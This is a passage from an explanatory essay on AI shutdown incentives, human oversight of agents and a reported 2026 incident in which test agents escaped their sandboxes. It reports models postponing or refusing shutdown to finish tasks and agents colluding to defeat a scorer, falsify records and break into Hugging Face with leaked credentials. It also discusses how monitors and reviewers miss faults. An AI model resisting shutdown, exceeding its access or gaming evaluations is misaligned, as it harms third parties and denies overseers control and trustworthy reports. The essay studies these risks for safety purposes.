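The proposed remedy is to build agents that are uncertain about their objective and treat a person's decision to stop them as evidence about it. The main objection is that this helps only if the agent's probability estimates are accurate enough. Suppose the order has a 0.6 chance of being good, but the agent puts the chance at 0.99. If its owner errs 5% of the time, the agent acts without asking her, even though it is still uncertain and still aims to serve her. Her average result is then 2, compared with 5.5 if it had asked.

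An agent can also be uncertain about what someone wants and still rule out the truth. It might be very unsure how the owner weighs price against freshness, yet assign zero probability to her caring about allergens. When she refuses the cheap flour because of allergens, the agent has to find another explanation, and the best fit may be that she made a mistake. More refusals of the same kind would then make her seem less reliable and give the agent less reason to ask her next time.

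Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept part of this, warning designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait for approval but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. So a company can't simply make its agent doubt everything. The added doubt would reduce the agent's usefulness more in complicated jobs, where people might most want it to defer.

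Later work has extended the model, but the problem remains. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the bell curve and the particular model of human error, which they consider unrealistic. They show that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates her preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate what she values. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and the paper advises against building agents on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. These results help a designer work out whether a given agent would defer, but they wouldn't make an agent that overlooks allergens consider them.

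Another limitation of the basic game is that the agent can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might do better by disabling the switch, studying those sources and then deciding for itself. For these reasons, it seems unwise to rely on an agent's incentives without also having permission settings that it can't override.

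### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game is played once, but a deployed agent must repeatedly choose between acting and asking. Overman and Bayati (2025) model this repeated choice in *The Oversight Game*. They leave the trained agent unchanged and add a layer around it. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the layer chooses "play" (act) or "ask". At the same time, the person chooses "trust" or "oversee".

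| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can let it stand, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible. Safety then depends on whether asking serves the agent's interests.

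Their main theorem gives a condition under which more autonomy for the agent can't hurt the person. It requires that the game be a "Markov potential game". In such a game, one shared quantity, the potential Φ, tracks each player's gains from changing their own behaviour. If the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation, and the person's policy stays the same, the two values change as follows:

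- Change in the agent's value = change in Φ
- Change in the person's value = change in Φ + change in U

U is a part of the person's value that depends on what the agent does but not on the person's choices. The second requirement, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that U doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. If the agent benefits from no longer asking, Φ has risen, and since U hasn't fallen, the person can't be worse off.

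The ask-burden assumption fails if people benefit from answering the agent's questions. Suppose the bakery owner is training an apprentice who learns the trade by answering them. If acting alone raises Φ by 3 but deprives the apprentice of practice worth 5, the agent gains 3 and the apprentice loses 2 overall.

A designer can meet both requirements by giving the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then trivial, as Overman and Bayati say, because whatever raises one player's value raises the other's by the same amount. They also prove a version for rewards that match only approximately. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, and γ is the discount factor (the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's), a switch that benefits the agent can cost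 the person at most

4κ ÷ (1 − γ)

This limit can be very loose. With a γ of 0.99 and a κ of only 0.1, it is 40.

Overman and Bayati tested the shared reward in a grid where an agent had learned an efficient route to a goal. They then placed lava across the route in three places. The simulated overseer didn't know the way to the goal and could only substitute a random safe move. At the start of training, about 15% of the agent's behaviour broke the safety rule by their measure. After 2,500 rounds none did, and the agent and overseer had each cut their interventions from about half of all steps to 28.2%. Overman and Bayati also ran the game on 144 office and household tasks with software tools, such as granting guests access to a smart lock. Two language models played the agent and the "human", so the results don't show how real people would learn to oversee.

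The shared reward can be as incomplete as the purchasing agent's goal, because it penalises only actions that somebody has listed as unsafe. The theorem's protection therefore covers only what the person in the model cares about, which may leave out things that matter to the real person.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The coffee example suggests that many goals favour staying on, but it doesn't show how many. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a counting problem. It uses Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

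They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to reach its goals from there, taken over a range of possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite when the agent gives weight to rewards in the distant future. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, because the agent stays in that state forever. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With nine places, the power is 9/10.

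To study shutdown, Turner and colleagues compare a reward function with all its rearrangements. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four final states, one of which is "off", and the rewards for staying in them are 8, 5, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign those rewards to the states, and "off" gets the 8 in only six of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by ending up in a different state. With 1,000 final states, shutdown would be best in only 1 of every 1,000 arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any reward function in many environments, and conclude that such agents would generally prevent their own deactivation if they could. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

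These theorems concern optimal policies, and no company trains an optimal agent for the real world. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit but expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also note that designers try to pick good rewards rather than draw them at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the requirement of optimality. It covers a wide range of decision procedures that a change of parameters can redirect towards other outcomes, including any procedure that depends only on expected utility. The result still depends on counting possible parameter settings, and training doesn't select among them evenly.

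Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Turner and colleagues' model can't show which rearrangements of values an agent might easily have ended up with, because it includes neither training nor the learning of values. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of bad arrangements without making the person any more dangerous.

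Thorstad also proposes replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Then either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, and counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of instrumental convergence. He argues that results about it predict behaviour better if agents will have chances to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

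Thorstad also argues more broadly that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help with its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a good reply to the argument he is attacking, which derives human extinction from the theorems. But a misaligned agent can cause harm without disempowering humanity. For example, a purchasing agent that raises its own spending limit has avoided correction, and it might not hold back if nobody gave it other goals that weigh against doing so.

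To show that language models understand such limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused to consider giving people tumours for research. This is some evidence that it can identify what people would object to, but weak evidence about what an agent does halfway through a real task.

### Experiments on replacement and shutdown

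For its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic stress-tested AI models in simulated companies. Under enough pressure, leading models chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep themselves running, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025).

Critics can fairly call such scenarios contrived, because researchers build the pressure into them. The results show that models sometimes make this choice, but not how often they would in an ordinary office. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small set of fixed scenarios may not represent other kinds of work, and that published scenarios can enter the training data of later models. If a later model behaves better on the same test, it may be safer, or it may recognise the test.

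Researchers can test for self-preservation without staging a crisis by checking whether a model's judgements about its own replacement are consistent. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) reports a "self-preservation rate", which would be 0% for a model with consistent judgements. Most of the models scored well above that, and some scored roughly 40 to 50% despite strong results on a difficult science test. A Claude Sonnet model had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and also did well on the science test, so capable models need not have much of this bias. The bias was strongest when the proposed replacement was only slightly better. However, the models were only answering questions, and giving a biased answer is very different from resisting an order.

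Biyani and colleagues took recordings of agents at work, cut each one at some point, inserted a request to stop and recorded what a model did next. The recordings came from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Seven models each faced 50 tasks or sessions from each source, with six kinds of request inserted at ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model failed if it postponed or refused the shutdown, or carried on with the task.

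An agent also needs to know who is asking, since a stranger might send a false order to stop. The main tests therefore let the model check a digital signature on the request. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests with no signature to check. In a separate experiment, they hid false stop requests in files and query results that the agent would read during its work, where the right response was to keep going. The Terminal-Bench results show how much the models differed:

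| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped by a false request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The off-switch game helps explain the pattern. An unsigned request is weak evidence of what the owner wants, so an agent that ignores it may be making a reasonable guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when it should have, but it also stopped for most of the false requests. Without signatures, Fable 5 did the reverse, but it complied every time once it could check signatures. A high failure rate without signatures is therefore poor evidence that a model resists shutdown in general.

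Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of them came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that it was genuine. Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons that models gave. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures and 22% of those on Terminal-Bench, the model said that the task came first. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. When told that its budget was nearly spent and that it must stop, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

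That is close to what the instrumental argument predicts, since stopping would have left the task undone. But a stated reason may not be the real cause, and on SWE-bench the model gave no reason for more than half of its failures. Some failures may also be mistakes. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop and did not ask for a delay, but chose the command for postponing. Excluding these would lower the SWE-chat failure rate from 1.4% to just over 1.1%.

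The recorded SWE-chat sessions partly address the complaint that the scenarios are contrived. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript was a test. With the shutdown request included, SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to real deployment transcripts. The two sets of programming tasks scored 0.95 and 0.98. The tested models may be better or worse than these judges at spotting a test.

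Biyani and colleagues tested only agents pursuing assigned tasks. They think agents that acquired a wrong goal in training may resist more, but they didn't test any. They also tested only how a model responds after it receives a request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop would score as fully compliant in *ShutdownMod*. They cite an experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, published in 2026, in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

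## How people lose the ability to intervene

People can also lose control of an agent that never resists them. The baker who stopped reading her agent's orders still had a working stop button, but nobody at the bakery could buy flour without the agent any more. This passive loss of control can begin when an agent works well and people check it less as a result. They then stop practising the task and following its details, so when the agent fails, they notice late or can't take over. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, so people may lose control without anyone deciding to give it up.

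### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers met this problem in factories and aircraft long before companies sold AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched, ready to take over. If designers thought operators were unreliable, they automated whatever they could, then left the operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

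Taking over a process requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner when they have to take over, and by then something is probably already going wrong with the process.

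The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

People can't watch an automated system constantly, so they lose track of what it is doing. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators write a log doesn't help much, because they can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

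If a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, even an attentive operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge also worried that later operators of automated plants would lack the experience of the first ones, who had once run the plants by hand. A plant could therefore run safely for years by relying on skills that new operators weren't learning.

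Bainbridge's argument draws on studies of process operators and pilots, whose work is partly physical, so we can't infer from it how fast a programmer or a baker would lose the ability to take over. Later research identifies another problem, which can occur even when people keep their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews work on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Experts have this tendency too, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

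### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), gives the data that the car recorded.

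Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes, it detected the driver turning the steering wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the period. He may have had his hands on the wheel for longer, because the system measured turning force and might not have registered a light touch.

The car warned the driver seven times to hold the wheel. Six of the warnings progressed to a chime, but none reached the second chime. This suggests that he touched the wheel after the warnings and then let go again. The car measured force on the wheel as a proxy for attention, so he could pass the check without watching the road.

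The driver's last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph. He didn't brake or steer away. Autopilot never detected the truck, so it didn't slow the car, and the collision warning didn't sound.

The investigators concluded that the crash was probably caused by the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. They added that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to roads with entry and exit ramps, but the software allowed it on this highway, which had ordinary junctions.

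The crash is good evidence for two parts of the sequence, checking less and responding late. It doesn't show loss of skill, since the driver had taken manual control about six minutes earlier, when the car slowed almost to a stop. Autopilot also wasn't misaligned in the narrow sense, because a more capable version with the same goal would have seen the truck.

Tesla shortened the time before the first warning in an update that September. At highway speed on a suitable road with no car ahead, the warning now came after two minutes without hands on the wheel. Drivers who ignored repeated warnings could lose automatic steering for an hour or until they restarted the car. But even with the shorter interval, a car going 74 mph could travel nearly two and a half miles before the first warning with nobody watching the road.

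### What people catch when they approve an agent's actions

A coding agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether users would catch an unsafe request, somebody has to show them one.

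Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. The published totals also show how far their catches overlapped:

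| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or 5%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16. Having the testers review what the classifier passed would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

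The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, and the set-up may have made people look less careful than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The exact rates may not carry over to other settings, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that these objections probably don't reverse the result.

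Anthropic's data from real use are harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the severity of the actions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to approving each action when the work affects other teams. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain riskier work.

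By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point given up this control by turning off the permission checks or telling the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Giving up control may not always increase the harm from misalignment. A person who stops approving commands loses little protection if they were catching only one dangerous command in seven, and may be safer if a better automated check replaces them.

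Auto mode also reproduces Bainbridge's problem. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The user then has to judge the cases where the agent and the classifier got stuck, and may not have reviewed anything for some time.

People may do better when the question is easier to judge. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably about taste or efficiency rather than danger, but the figure does suggest that people read plans and are willing to refuse them.

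### Whether overseeing an agent weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in a 2026 paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, judging whether each step is safe and keeping track of a plan that changes as the agent works. The agent produces text and actions faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* showed that passing tests is a poor guarantee of correct code.

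Over time, these users get less practice at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and noticing what is wrong. Beginners may never learn enough to take over. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that found loss of skill, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance after sustained use of AI. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity.

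This evidence is uneven. Much of it concerns chatbots, essays or older forms of automation, and some consists of developers describing their own boredom. Brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether somebody could stop a failing agent six months later. The slogan also blames oversight for a loss of ability that may come from giving up the task itself. A baker who still ordered flour by hand one week in four could oversee her agent in the other three and stay in contact with the mills.

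It is also unclear how much expertise a person needs. In Anthropic's data on coding agents, success depended on how well people understood the problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. Intermediate users did almost as well as experts. This suggests that people can lose some expertise and still work well with an agent, though completing a task is different from noticing when the agent does something dangerous.

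Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that users have to authorise an agent's actions as its plan unfolds, rather than just evaluate what a search engine returns. They add that agents are changing too fast for people's habits to catch up.

Weak oversight could also make the agents worse. Developers train many models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve their work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Users would then be less likely to review the work carefully, which would make the next round of feedback worse. An agent could also learn which problems people tend not to inspect. In experiments, agents have hidden failures by fabricating files or results, but Mitchell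 and colleagues present the full feedback loop as a possibility and don't report a case of it.

### AI companies that hand research to agents

AI research is one of the jobs people are now handing over to agents, and mistakes in it could affect every later agent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides this work into execution, review and decision-making. It defines the handoff as complete when agents do all three without human direction, review or authorisation.

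Companies have a strong incentive to keep reducing human review. Suppose an experiment takes ten hours of an agent's time and ten hours of human review. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from 20 hours to 11, and review takes up 91% of it. Making the agent even faster can save at most one more hour, while removing the review would save ten. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If only that wait were removed, a session would take about a fifth as long.

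The best-known measure of how far this has gone comes from Anthropic, which says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company used a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI collaborates under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

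The 26% figure is for August 2026 and comes from Anthropic's own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to its employees', which may let them check the figures in future.

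Pistillo and colleagues read too much into the 26% when they conclude in their summary that agents are increasingly taking over safety assessments and decisions to release models. By definition, a person still supervises AL4 work, and they write in the body of their report that people still make the consequential decisions. They do give early signs of change, including an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

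### The misalignment cycle

Pistillo and colleagues mainly worry about what happens if one of these research agents is misaligned. Such an agent could tamper with its successor's training data or reward signals so that the successor is misaligned too. It could also sabotage the evaluations that would reveal the problem. The company would then put a more capable misaligned agent to work on the generation after that. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle" and argue that human review would weaken as the cycle continued.

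Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as quoted by The Decoder, raises a similar possibility. It warns that if AI systems fully automate their own improvement, rare misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". In that scenario the misalignment itself would grow, which the check-interval model could not show.

Some steps in the cycle have already happened, but the ones that link one generation to the next have not, as far as the report shows:

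| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents do most of the research work | Companies report this themselves. By November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic |
| Some agents are misaligned and tests miss it | Partly observed. Agents have acted against their developers' wishes, and standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned |
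| A misaligned agent corrupts its successor | Conjecture |
| The successor is misaligned and more capable | Models are becoming more capable, but inherited misalignment of this kind is conjecture |
| Human review thins | Dedicated safety reviewers see a tiny share of agent activity, but the published figures don't track that share over time |
| Agents authorise major decisions | Not observed. People still make these decisions |

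A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing steps. Let m be the probability that the current generation is misaligned. Suppose that an aligned generation has a probability q of producing a misaligned successor that gets past review, and a misaligned generation has a probability r. Then the probability for the next generation is

m′ = q × (1 − m) + r × m

With invented values of 5% for the first generation and 5% for q, the results are:

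| r | Fifth generation is misaligned | Long-run probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 95% | 20% | 50% |

If misaligned agents are no more likely than aligned ones to produce misaligned successors, the risk stays at 5%. It grows substantially only if misaligned agents usually pass on their misalignment and review usually misses it. Even in the first row, a misaligned generation could do more harm than an earlier one, because each generation is more capable than the last. The calculation also treats misalignment as all or nothing, but real models may be partly misaligned.

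### How thin the review is

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at a time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system examined records of the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 went to people. Since the system flagged one or two records in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that there were 50 to 100 million records a week. People therefore reviewed at most about one record in a million.

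By one estimate, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of internal coding work at OpenAI reached a dedicated safety reviewer. Such figures leave out engineers who read an agent's code as part of their job, so the summary of the estimates is misleading when it describes them as the share of agent activity that people review. A small share could also be adequate. If the monitors that select cases reliably picked out the worst ones, reviewing 50 a week might be enough.

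Nobody outside the companies knows whether the people who review flagged cases catch the faults in them. Pistillo and colleagues report that developers have tested their automated monitors with planted faults but have not published similar tests of these reviewers. The researchers propose planting faults throughout the agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Apollo already runs such tests on monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has a professional interest in the proposal, but there is no obvious other way to learn the catch rate.

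A sudden problem could also overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to finish. A company would probably assign more staff in an emergency, but the added staff would be new to the work. Even when people spot a problem quickly, the agent may keep running. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

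Agents may steer even the decisions that are reserved for people. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how much the agents influenced them, because we would also need to know how often people without such an adviser chose the same option. But a chief executive who sees only the options and evidence that an agent has prepared could easily approve a release without knowing what the agent left out.

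### What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners against autonomous weapons similarly worried that soldiers might do no more than press a button when a machine prompted them. In 2013, the organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for what such soldiers would lack. Liu and Xu (2025) observe in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase still has no agreed definition and that supporters of the idea disagree about how to apply it.

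Their own account requires that people understand how the system reaches its decisions, that they have effective ways to intervene, and that responsibility for the outcome can be traced to a person. Another definition they discuss adds that people need enough time to make an informed choice. The Tesla driver had a working brake and legal responsibility for the car, but he wasn't following the road closely enough to know he needed to brake. The testers who approved dangerous commands had the information on the screen and the power to refuse, but most didn't use them.

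The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their version on a theory of moral responsibility. Under that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that produced it responds to reasons for and against it, and the process is the person's own. In the bakery, purchasing would have to change when there was a good reason, such as an allergen warning. The owner would also have to be able to regard the process as hers, which is difficult if she no longer knows how it chooses a mill. She wouldn't have to approve every order, and a well-designed rule could give her more control than approving a hundred orders without reading them.

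The main reply to Bainbridge's pessimism is that organisations can design processes that give people meaningful control, which takes more than putting a person at the end. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers sometimes record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's decision doesn't influence theirs. They also suggest grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together, and having people regularly do the task without AI. Reviewers should take breaks and rotate between jobs, and they should not benefit from approving the work. Bainbridge suggested similar measures in 1983, such as a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that isn't possible.

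Other industries already test whether people are paying attention. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. A company could similarly plant faulty actions among an agent's requests, and give reviewers who miss too many of them a rest or more training. Such tests may make reviewers look better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests also involve monitoring employees, and a manager could misuse the results to judge performance.

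These remedies seem likely to help, but little direct evidence shows that they preserve people's ability to oversee AI agents over months or years. They also take time, which companies adopted agents to save, and early research suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might require the greatest investment in training, but that expense is hard to justify after two years without a problem.

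Training also can't make people fast enough to stop every failure. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she concluded that they should not build the plant.

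## When test agents acted outside their limits in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted three days, and OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were responsible until a week after it ended.

Most of the detail comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August and from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second investigation examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used other AI agents for much of the reading. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the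 investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could redact non-public information. The counts below are therefore estimates.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked, and the instructions forbid any other method. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. It ran each agent in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and other agents.

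About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards.

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible by accident, because the vulnerability can't produce the flag. In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

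Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way, so they spent days trying to defeat that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set it up, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

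### How isolated agents came to work together

The sandboxes all got their software packages from one internal server, which let users see one another's activity. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents there and left a request for help where they would see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

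The group soon had projects and managers. One agent with a large remaining budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Its recruits tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the record of what they had done, and interfere with the scoring.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought its private datasets might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them with the group. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and hundreds of others stopped their work to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours by then took part, and the total number of participants reached about 700.

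The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI concludes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score. The investigators had an AI agent tag the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer, 89 with an interest in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 with a wish to help other agents. The categories overlap and nobody checked the tags closely, so they don't settle the disagreement.

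### When it began and what ended it

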